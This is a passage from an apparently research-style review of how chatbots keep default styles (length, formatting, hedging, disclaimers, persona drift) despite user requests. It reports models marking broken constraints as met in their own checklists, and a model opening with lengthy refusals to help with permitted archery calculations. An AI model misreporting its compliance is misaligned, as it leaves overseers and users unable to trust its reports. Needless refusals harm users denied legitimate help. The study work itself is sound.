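Broad tests of compliance, such as Guo and Wolfe's, are of little help here. Narrower benchmarks use constraints that a short program can check, such as using a word at least a certain number of times. The best known is IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint. By 2025, many models, including some very small ones, scored above 80% on it.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. They wrote 58 new types and attached them to requests from real users to make IFBench, a set of 300 prompts. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. If the suspicion is right, a model can learn to follow particular requests without becoming much better at following requests in general. The change to ChatGPT could be an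 example, since Altman's announcement mentioned only one punctuation mark.

A low score on IFBench isn't evidence of a persistent default, though. One of its constraints is to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, which would be difficult even for a writer with no habits. GPT-4.1 failed more than half of such constraints, yet it removed all Markdown from Freeburg's essays. The benchmark also records only success or failure, so its scores don't indicate whether a failed reply resembled the model's default.

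A later benchmark, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), shows that the scope of a request matters. It tested 17 models on drafting documents under constraints on content and form. In some tasks each constraint applied to one section, for example that it be in German, while in others every constraint applied to the whole document. The score is roughly the proportion of constraints the model met.

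| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models found tasks with whole-document constraints harder, even though those tasks contained far fewer constraints. This matters for style because a request such as "no bullet points" normally applies to the whole reply. Part of the difficulty may be that more sections give a model more chances to slip. A model that breaks a rule in 3% of sections will break it somewhere in about a quarter of its ten-section documents. But GPT-5 nano, a small model that did badly on single sections, beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on whole documents, so lack of ability can't be the full explanation. The scores cover content as well as form, and a language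 model judged some of the constraints, so they don't isolate the effect of a default style.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to reply only in JSON, a strict notation for data. Only 13% of replies passed, and almost all the others failed because a program couldn't read them as JSON. The cause may have been the Markdown code-block marks that chatbots often put around data, which would be enough to fail this test. If so, a formatting habit persisted despite a request that ruled it out only indirectly, much as the em dash persisted despite the ban on Markdown.

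### Which way models miss a requested length

Length benchmarks are more informative about defaults because a pull towards a default length should make replies too long when users ask for short ones and too short when they ask for long ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, combined 360 tasks with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of request: exactly, at most and at least. They gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models. Half the tasks were in Chinese, for which they counted characters instead of words. For requests to match a length exactly, they calculated the relative error

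d = (observed length − requested length) / requested length

and gave a reply 100 × e^(5d) points if it was too short and 100 × e^(−2d) if it was too long. A reply of half the requested length therefore gets 8 points, and one that is half as long again gets 37. They were more lenient towards long replies because a user can cut text more easily than add it.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best on exact lengths, with an average of 75.4 points, and 23 of the 26 models scored about 60 or less. Upper limits were easier, with 19 models averaging above 90 on "at most" requests, but any ordinary reply satisfies a limit of 8,192 words.

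The replies largely erred towards a medium length. With "at most" requests, most of the overshoot came at limits of 16 or 32 words. With "at least" requests, 23 models scored above 90 for lengths up to 512 words, but 18 scored below 40 at 8,192. On exact requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by an average of 91% at 16 words, 9% at 512 and 42% at 8,192. The 91% figure is less reliable than the others because a few very long replies to a 16-word request can greatly raise the average.

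When users asked for long texts, some models' output length barely changed with the number of words requested. GPT-4o missed exact requests for 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 words by 43%, 70% and 86%. Its low scores imply that nearly all these replies were too short, so the errors correspond to average lengths of about 1,170, 1,230 and 1,150 words.

This limit depends partly on training. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained to write long texts. At 8,192 words it scored 26, compared with 4 for Meta's own tuned version. But it did worse at moderate lengths. Its average error was 98% at 512 words and 143% at 1,024 words, compared with 24% and 48% for Meta's version. An average error above 100% is only possible if many replies are too long. Training on long texts seems to have raised the model's usual length, and requests for shorter texts then failed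 to bring it down. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues didn't record how long the replies were without a length request, so the results don't yield persistence shares. Errors in judging length could also explain the results. When asked to report the length of their own replies, the four models shown as examples gave figures that were too low for short replies and too high for long ones. A model that makes these errors would write too much when asked for a short reply and too little when asked for a long one, even if it had no preference for a default length. One of the four, GLM-4-9B-Chat, mostly reported the requested length, whatever it had written.

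Counting is part of the problem for small models. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small models made larger errors in estimating their length as the text grew, and their errors in meeting a requested length grew in the same way. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) addresses this by having the model write visible countdown markers as it goes. Recent models count better. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counted up to 317 items in a list with only a few isolated errors, though it failed soon after that. Miscounting is therefore an unlikely explanation when a strong model writes 180 words instead of 100, but a plausible one when it misses a target of several thousand words.

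### Very short answers and the wording of the request

Very short answers show little sign of a default length. In their main test, Zhan and colleagues asked eleven models to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models hit the number in 49% of attempts. Another 31.5% of answers were too short and 19.3% too long, whereas a pull towards a longer default would make long answers more common than short ones. The average miss was 0.71 words, so if the models would normally have written 100 words, the persistence share would be below 1%. Most of these failures look like counting slips, since six of the models succeeded 89% of the time when they could write anything from 8 to 12 words.

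Zhan and colleagues mainly studied the wording of the request. Compliance was 49% for "Answer using exactly N words," about 28% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N," and 19% for "Use no word count except N." A positive sentence that put the number at the end also reduced compliance, from 55% to 37% in nine models. Five people who read six of the wordings nearly always took them to require exactly N words.

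A persistence share therefore describes a model's response to the particular wording of a request. Freeburg banned em dashes with one negative sentence, and GPT-4.1's 34% might have been lower or higher if the request had been, for example, to use only commas and full stops.

### A word limit for the models of 2026

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data on length in recent models, though style wasn't its subject. It gave twenty models ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. The prompt warned that anything beyond the limit would be discarded before grading, so exceeding it could only lose points.

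| Model | Average words | Briefs over 3,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Eleven of the twenty models exceeded the limit in more than half their briefs. Claude Fable 5.1's average is within the limit only because a content filter cut nine of its briefs short.

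GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of 7,084 words when the prompt contained no limit. With a limit, all 50 of its briefs were between 2,146 and 2,504 words, so the request removed all of the excess, and the narrow range shows that the model can control its length. Claude Opus 5's briefs with a limit ranged from 2,846 to 7,069 words. If Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would also have written about 7,000 words without a limit, their persistence shares would be around 16% and 56%. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which exceeded the limit in every brief at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

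The prompt also asked for twelve sections and told the models to be thorough and to name dates, units and figures, so a model that ran over may have been giving those instructions more weight than the limit, rather than just following a trained default. The limit did hurt the content somewhat, as GPT-6 Astra scored 0.56 without it and 0.49 with it, where 1 is a perfect brief. Still, seven models stayed within the limit every time, so the request was feasible, and the overruns count as overrides whatever caused them. All the tasks were military planning briefs, and a 100-word limit on an email might produce a different ranking.

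The same limit may have had the opposite effect on a model that writes short answers by default. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged fewer than 1,800 words when the prompt contained no limit and 2,090 when it allowed up to 3,000. It may have treated the maximum as a suggested length. An answer of that length satisfies the request, but a user who sets a generous limit hoping for a short answer could get a longer one.

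## Hedging after a request for a direct answer

Hedging is the hardest default to judge because removing a hedge can change the meaning of a reply, which removing bullet points rarely does. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may deduct the cost of repainting from the deposit and adds, "Give me a direct answer." If the reply begins "Probably not", the "probably" may be a habit, or it may reflect real uncertainty about the law.

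A chatbot's hedge is ambiguous in the same way as a midpoint answer on a survey scale, which may reflect a moderate view or a habit. Survey researchers have no separate record of the respondent's opinion to compare with the answer, but chatbot testers can often check whether the model is right, because many questions have a known answer. If a model hedges as often on questions it nearly always gets right as on questions it often gets wrong, its hedges are mostly habit.

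### Kinds of hedge

"Probably not" is an *uncertainty hedge*, which qualifies a particular claim. "I'm not a lawyer" is a *stock disclaimer*, which appears because of the subject, regardless of what the answer is or how certain it is. "Landlords and tenants often see this differently" is a *refusal to take a side*, the closest of the three to a midpoint answer.

The wording of a hedge doesn't always show whether it expresses real doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. An employee who tells a manager "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that the manager did. A chatbot trained on such text could easily learn to use "might" the same way.

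Automatic judges can miss these distinctions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) instructs a judge model to count opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all as hedging. That may be adequate for measuring how firmly a model argues, but a tester can't use the count to determine whether the tenant got a "probably" or a disclaimer. People find the task difficult too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters labelled answers as hedged, qualified or assertive. Their agreement was at first 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 1 after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

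### A two-by-two test

To tell whether a model hedges out of habit or because it is uncertain, a tester can first ask it each of a set of factual questions twenty times, with no instruction about style. Questions the model gets right at least 19 times form the known group, and those it gets right 5 to 15 times form the uncertain group. Questions it always gets wrong are best kept separate, since a model that repeats the same mistake may show no sign of doubt. The tester then asks the questions in both groups again in new conversations, with and without a request for a direct answer, and counts the replies that contain a hedge.

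Here are some invented results:

| | Hedged, no request | Hedged, direct answer requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain questions | 80% | 60% |
| Known questions | 40% | 25% |

If the requested rate is zero, the persistence share is 0.75 on uncertain questions and 0.63 on known ones. By that measure the model does worse on the uncertain questions, where its hedges are most likely to be honest. The persistence share is therefore misleading for hedging unless the tester separates uncertain questions from known ones.

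The 25% hedging rate that remains on known questions may reflect trained style, but some of that hedging could be warranted. A model that is right 19 times out of 20 is still wrong once, and some questions are ambiguous even when the answer key isn't. On uncertain questions, where the rate is 60%, all of the hedging may be honest.

The request also changes how well hedging signals uncertainty. If half of all questions are uncertain, the share of hedged replies that concern uncertain questions rises from 67% to 71% after the request, so a hedge becomes a slightly better warning. But the share of *unhedged* replies that concern uncertain questions also rises, from 25% to 35%. The user gets direct answers more often but has less reason to trust them. A tester who only counted hedges would see fewer of them and record an improvement.

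### What the Model Spec asks for

The uncertainty guideline in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models, as a rule of thumb, to mention their uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Another guideline discourages excessive hedging and stock disclaimers.

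Two of the Spec's examples would fit the two-by-two test. In both, the user asks for an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a text. The hash of "hello" appears widely online, so a model can memorise it, and the Spec treats adding "If I remember correctly" to the right answer as a minor fault. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so the preferred reply is that it isn't sure and that the user should run a dedicated tool.

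The Spec also distinguishes useful hedges from vague ones. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, a good reply gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. Answering that it's hard to say and all speculation breaks the guidelines, though it expresses much the same uncertainty.

The ranking implies a rule for when to hedge. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *g* what the user gains from a right answer without a hedge rather than with one, and *l* what the user loses from a wrong answer without a hedge rather than with one. Leaving out the hedge is better on average when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, which means when

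*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If the harm of a confident mistake is nine times the benefit of a plain right answer, the model should drop the hedge above 90% certainty. A user who asks for directness presumably values it more. If the request doubles the benefit, *g*, the threshold falls to 82%. Some of the drop from 80% to 60% in the example could therefore be right, because the request gives the model a reason to hedge less on moderately uncertain questions. But if the harm is 999 times the benefit, as it might be with a wild mushroom, doubling *g* only moves the threshold from 99.9% to 99.8%, so the request should have almost no effect.

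Refusals to take a side are harder to test, since a contested question has no agreed correct answer. The Spec treats balance as a default that users can change. In its example, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides, and the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Presenting both sides after that would be an override. A tester could make the same request on contested questions and on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side, and a model that stays neutral on both has a habit of neutrality.

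### Too few hedges on facts

In most experiments on short factual questions, models hedge too little. Sadi and colleagues put 142 questions to five open-weight models. They asked each question once in full and once without a detail it needed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was some indication of an error. But someone given a random wrong answer and a random right one could identify the wrong one from the wording only about 56% of the time. The models made more errors because of missing details, yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

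These numbers roughly fill in the half of the two-by-two table with no request for directness. The match is loose because a lucky guess counts as a right answer. The standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging, and Sadi and colleagues counted "likely" as qualified rather than hedged. Even so, only 11% of right answers were hedged, so a request for directness could remove little hedging from them.

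In other settings hedges say more. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system in which a model gives its own knowledge as a separate "as far as I know" claim, and grouped the claims by their wording:

| Wording of the claim | Correct, Qwen model | Correct, Llama model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
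| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Removing all these words would leave a user unable to tell an 80% claim from a 28% one. But the Qwen model used none of them in 67% of its answers.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a hedging phrase keeps its meaning from one task to another, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence with a hedge, they sampled more replies to the same question and measured the model's confidence as the share of those replies that didn't contradict the sentence. The average across all sentences with "I think" is then the confidence that phrase stands for in that model. This is a lenient test, because a model can use "perhaps" for 90% confidence as long as it does so consistently.

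The averages for different phrases were close together and shifted between datasets. The models seemed to rank phrases fairly consistently across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as one of the "phrases". For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between datasets was 0.88 with those sentences included and 0.27 without them. Whether that model hedged was informative, but its choice between "I think" and "possibly" was much less so.

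Readers may also misjudge hedging words, because models attach substantially different probabilities to them than people do, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). A prompt tested in *MetaFaith* (2025) addresses this by giving the model a list of phrases with probabilities, such as 71% for "likely" and 87% for "highly likely".

Training models to hedge honestly can make them hedge too much. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), fine-tuned models matched their wording to their confidence better than before. But two of the versions did worse in some cases, mostly on questions where the model had high confidence, and their answers were less decisive than they should have been. The known questions in a two-by-two test are meant to detect this kind of hedging.

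### Caution in advice

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and collected 35,055 replies from 41 models. A judge model detected a recommendation to consult a professional in 85% of the replies. This figure may be somewhat high, because human coders found such a recommendation in only 74% of the replies they checked, and they often disagreed with each other about whether a reply contained one.

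The models gave this recommendation in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients and 66% of replies to clinicians. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in 86% of replies to patients and 18% of replies to clinicians, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly adjusted, with 94% and 93%. The clinician's messages didn't ask for directness, but the results show that some models can leave out a cautious sentence when it would be pointless.

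Sadi and colleagues found no such drop when a user claimed expertise. They asked 50 safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and found a caveat in 91% of answers to anonymous users and 94% of those to users who said they were physicians. But some of these questions are hard to answer without a warning, so the high rates are weak evidence of a habit.

The trend for explicit disclaimers differs from that for referrals. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, not mere suggestions to see a doctor. The disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model. In the later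 study by Flathers and colleagues, 21 of the 41 models included such a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Of two later models from the same developer, Qwen 3.7 Plus included one in 15% of replies to clinicians and 69% of replies to caregivers, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in at most 4% of replies to any of the three kinds of user. This suggests that disclaimers are a default developers can remove.

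OpenAI has deliberately reduced caveats. *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that users had found the previous model overly cautious or preachy. When asked to help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, the old model began with a long account of what it couldn't help with, while the new one went straight to the formula and the measurements it needed. OpenAI doesn't report how often either model added caveats.

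### Asking for confidence

Most of these studies vary the question or the user, but *SteerConf* (2025) varies the request. It uses instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident" and asks for an answer with a confidence score. In the wording reproduced in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the "confident" instruction tells the model to avoid "giving a right answer with low confidence", and the "very confident" one adds that it should give high confidence on almost all answers. This difference matters for any test of directness because a model could follow the first instruction and still express doubt where it has any, but would have to hide most of its doubt to follow the second.

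*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence on the effects of pressing a model for a direct answer. Adding cues about attitude to a prompt consistently raised models' stated confidence and weakened the link between that confidence and the probabilities the models assigned internally. Telling a model to make its stated confidence match those probabilities had no significant effect. The study measured stated confidence rather than hedging in ordinary replies, but its results suggest that a demand for certainty could remove hedges that reflect real uncertainty along with habitual ones.

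### Should caution yield to the request?

One argument for keeping warnings even when users ask for none is that users don't know in advance which answers are doubtful, so they can't make an informed decision to give up the warnings. The many unhedged errors in *Wrong with Confidence* make this a serious concern. Sharma and colleagues recommend making medical disclaimers a "non-optional safety feature" because people may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's. Developers also have an incentive to keep disclaimers, because *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without one as unacceptable. Under that rule, a model that dropped the disclaimer at the user's request would fail.

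The argument against routine warnings is that users can't tell which replies to doubt if every reply has one. Someone who sees Qwen 3.5 Plus's disclaimer 91% of the time learns almost nothing from seeing it again. The disclaimer may also give false reassurance. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes some replies to people with eating disorders that seemed more benign because they opened with a warning or a referral to a specialist, but then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe.

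A very common caution can still be informative if it applies to a particular claim. Of 541 replies in *Curbside Chatbots* that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or said the drug shouldn't be the first choice. A patient who asked for a direct answer would still need this information.

Both positions favor disclaimers that depend on the case. Sharma and colleagues want them to adapt to how serious the case is, and the scoring guide in *WildSEEK* (2026) rewards a specific disclaimer where a reply stands in for professional judgement and no disclaimer where none is warranted. These studies give neither side evidence about how disclaimers affect users. Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers but didn't measure whether people who saw one acted more safely. Until someone does, the case for keeping a stock disclaimer after a user has asked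 for a direct answer is fairly weak, much weaker than the case for keeping a specific warning. A reply to the tenant can be both direct and honest in one sentence, such as "Probably not, unless you damaged the walls."

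## Return to the default in long conversations

Suppose the tenant who asked for plain prose gets it, then asks about the inventory, the photographs and the small claims court. By the fifteenth reply, the model has gone back to bullet points. A test of single replies would count the request as a success because the model followed it at first.

### Three ways to lose a request

To write each reply, a chatbot rereads the conversation, up to a maximum length called the *context window*. Once a conversation outgrows the window, or a product trims it to save money, the oldest messages drop out. A request in a dropped message can then affect new replies only through the earlier replies it shaped.

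A request can also lose influence while it is still visible to the model. The model's attention mechanism divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens of the conversation. A request of 20 tokens makes up 2% of a conversation of 1,000 tokens but only 0.04% of one of 50,000. A model can learn to give instructions more than their proportional share, but every later message still takes some of the weight. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found drift within eight rounds of conversation and proposed this "attention decay" as one cause.

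In other cases the model can repeat the request word for word but still doesn't follow it, perhaps because a newer message prompts a different style or because the trained habit is too strong.

A tester can count tokens to check whether the request has dropped out of the context window. To check whether the model can still recall it, the tester can copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy what the user requested. If the model can, the tester can repeat the request late in the conversation. If the requested style returns, the model had probably been giving the original request less weight. If it doesn't, something else is overriding the request. Recall and weight are hard to separate, because a model that can find a request when asked about it may still give it little weight when writing about another topic.

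### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tracks two requested styles through very long conversations. The researchers had a model write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They then played every script to each of three models three times: once with no persona, once with a standing instruction to be sarcastic and annoying but still useful, and once with an instruction to be cold, formal and free of empathy. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, each model's runs of a script differed only in the instruction and the resulting replies.

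A judge model scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on five qualities. For the sarcastic persona, Reani and colleagues used harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, and for the cold persona, empathic language and human-likeness. They then compared each reply with the same model's reply at the same turn of the same script without a persona:

distance to default = |score with persona − score without persona|

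Both instructions worked well at first, and then the distances shrank:

| Model | Persona | Early distance | Late distance | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
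| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

The last column shows roughly how far the late replies had moved back towards the default (100% would be a complete return), if the early replies are treated as the requested style. The cold persona is the better guide to ordinary style requests because its instruction asked for a neutral tone, which a user might well want from a medical chatbot. The sarcastic persona's instruction told the model to try to make the user angry, which a developer may have good reasons to train against. The cold persona faded most in conversations about mental health, where the distance fell by 1.29 points over 100 turns, compared with about 0.6 in finance and entertainment.

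The evidence has two problems. The judge didn't see the persona instruction, but with each reply it received three human-rated examples, selected by persona, subject and stage of the conversation. If the cold persona's late examples were warmer than its early ones, they could have created a trend in the scores. The examples can't explain everything, though, because Gemini's sarcasm hardly faded under the same procedure. The judge's scores also matched human ratings much more closely for empathic language (a correlation of 0.97) than for human-likeness (0.54), so the rise in empathic language, by 0.48 to 0.82 points, is the more reliable result.

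The cause of the fading is also unclear. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window to manage long conversations, and they don't report whether the persona instruction always stayed inside it. If it dropped out, that could explain the fading. Gemini's steady sarcasm doesn't show that the instruction stayed in the window, because a model can keep up a tone by imitating its own earlier replies.

### Why the default needs its own path

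A cold persona that becomes warmer isn't necessarily returning to the default. Suppose its empathy score rises from 2 to 3 during a conversation. If the default stays at 5, the distance shrinks from 3 to 2, a third of the way back. But if the default rises from 5 to 6 because the user has begun to describe a bereavement, the distance is still 3, and the instruction has as much effect as before. If the replies had only become erratic, they would stray in both directions, and their average distance from the default wouldn't steadily shrink.

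The default did move in this study, though in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-V3's cold replies rose by an average of 0.82 points on the two scores, but their distance from the default fell by 1.15. If the cold replies nearly always scored below the default, the default must have become about 0.33 points colder. The same subtraction gives 0.29 for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-4o-mini. So between 29% and 42% of the convergence came from the default becoming colder, and the table overstates how far the cold replies moved.

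Even a matched path can be misleading near the end of a scale. A very cold persona has little room to become colder, so erratic replies would mostly be closer to the default. Testing a persona warmer than the default would have helped to rule out this explanation, because that persona would have had to become colder to converge on the default.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) also compared personas with a default. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds and answered a personality questionnaire at ten points along the way. Their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character to play. The instruction was still in context throughout, since each model's longest conversation fit well within its context window. Fidelity to the character fell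 more when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character, as one would expect if later text outweighs the instruction. Few users will see the full effect, since these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats.

Long conversations can also draw a model away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity and found that conversations about therapy and philosophy often moved them away from their usual assistant character, while coding conversations generally didn't. *ContextEcho* (2026) found this drift in much longer coding sessions, however, and replacing the older messages with a summary didn't reliably undo it. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by comparing a persona's current answer with its first answer to the same question. A measure like this would count movement in either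 direction as drift, so it can't show a return to the default.

### Constraints that models recall and break

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models stop following instructions because they forget them. Seven models each wrote research proposals for 38 briefs and revised them over six turns. Each brief had five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size. In one condition, the user only wrote "Continue." In another, the user pressed for more novelty, a stronger design or an additional component.

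After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the objective, the constraints and the forbidden moves. Using a copy kept the question from acting as a reminder in the original conversation. In the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite runs that Kruthof re-scored turn by turn, recall was at least 99.7% after each of the five turns. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so no constraint had dropped out of it.

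The models still broke constraints. The table shows the share of final proposals that stretched or violated at least one constraint, according to a judge (Claude Opus 4.6), even though the model had restated the brief correctly. In the last column, the user applied the same pressure, but the model also had to review the brief after turns 2 and 4.

| Model | "Continue." | Pressure | Pressure with reminders |
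| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 55% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 93% | 92% |

Pressure raised the rate in every model, but the differences between models were larger than this increase. Reminders helped Qwen3-235B, which suggests that it had been giving the brief less weight. They did almost nothing for Llama 3.3 70B, so it was probably following the user's newer demands over the constraints even when the constraints had just been repeated. The timing in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also suggests that newer demands overrode the brief. Its rate was 42% at turn 1, jumped to 79% at turn 2 and reached 87% by turn 5. If attention to the brief had simply decayed, the rate should have climbed more evenly.

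The rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as judge, they ranged from 42% to 99% across the seven models under pressure. Most of the failures Claude Opus 4.6 found were stretched constraints rather than clear violations. People who rated a sample of the proposals found a clear violation in 15 of 41 written under pressure and in 2 of 26 written in a single reply, so human ratings also support the effect of a longer, pressured conversation.

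Some of these failures may not be overrides. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's later instruction takes precedence over an earlier one, and "add one more component" can conflict with a tight budget. But a model that exceeds the budget for this reason ought to tell the user. Kruthof found 282 departures from a constraint in the five commercial models, and the final message openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of them. The prompt required a closing checklist, and 229 of the departures appeared in one. The checklist marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases. Asking a chatbot whether it is still following a request is therefore an unreliable way to check.

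These were constraints on research designs, and six turns is short. Leins and colleagues tested something closer to style in more recent models. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD for 28 turns, and the symptoms faded from the student's replies. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of fading by 35–38%, a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%, and an instruction naming the specific behaviours that had faded reduced it by 87%. Each intervention applied only to the next reply, which may be one reason why repeating the persona did so little.

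None of these experiments counted bullets, dashes or words from turn to turn. They make it plausible that lists would replace the tenant's prose, but they don't show how many replies that would take.

### Stability in surveys and in models

*Measuring Extreme Response Style* (Greenleaf, 1992) used surveys of American adults from 1975 and 1987 and found that a person's tendency to pick extreme answers was stable over a long survey. The tendency was also about as common in the population in 1987 as in 1975, though that doesn't show that individuals stayed the same.

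Hui and Triandis had concluded in 1985 that response styles shift gradually, because neighbouring parts of a questionnaire resembled each other more than distant parts did. Weijters (2006), in *Response Styles in Consumer Research*, tested both ideas on their data and on new answers from 604 Belgians to 112 unrelated statements, using models of this form:

style in one part = λ × lasting style + β × style in the previous part + error

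The lasting style is a latent variable, which the researcher infers from many answers instead of observing directly. On a standardised scale, λ averaged 0.71 and β only 0.15. The model still explained 71% of the variance without the carry-over from the previous part, but only 55% without the lasting style. In a later article, *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) called the two styles "largely but not completely consistent" over a questionnaire.

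Response styles are only moderately stable over longer periods. When Weijters gave the same people different statements a year apart, a lasting component explained between 44% (for disagreeing) and 58% (for extreme answers) of the variation in style on each occasion. Wetzel, Lüdtke and colleagues, in *The stability of extreme response style and acquiescence over eight years*, found averages of 49% to 59% in a German panel. The evidence is stronger for extreme answers than for acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Kieruj and Moors (2013), in *Response style behavior*, found extreme responding on all six scale lengths they tested, ranging from 5 to 11 points, but only weak signs of acquiescence.

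The same equation would suit chatbots. The lasting style would be the model's default, and the carry-over would be how much one bulleted reply raises the chance of another. To estimate both, a tester could ask many models unrelated questions in long conversations, without requesting a style, and check whether the models that use the most bullets early also use the most late. Repeating this in new conversations, and months later with the same version of each model, would correspond to the survey studies over one and eight years.

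That would show that a *ranking* is stable, which is what Weijters measured. The ranking could stay the same even if all respondents chose the midpoint more often as they got tired. A chatbot user also cares about the level, because a reply with twice as many bullets is worse even if every other model has doubled its bullets too.

The existing studies of chatbots don't show either kind of stability. The runs without a persona in the study by Reani and colleagues come closest, but three models are too few to rank, and 13 of their 15 default scores trended up or down over the 100 turns. The survey results also describe people who hadn't been asked to answer differently. A requested style is stable in the equivalent sense if its distance from the default doesn't shrink. Gemini's sarcasm nearly met that standard, and none of the cold personas did.

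## Separating style from compliance by asking for opposites

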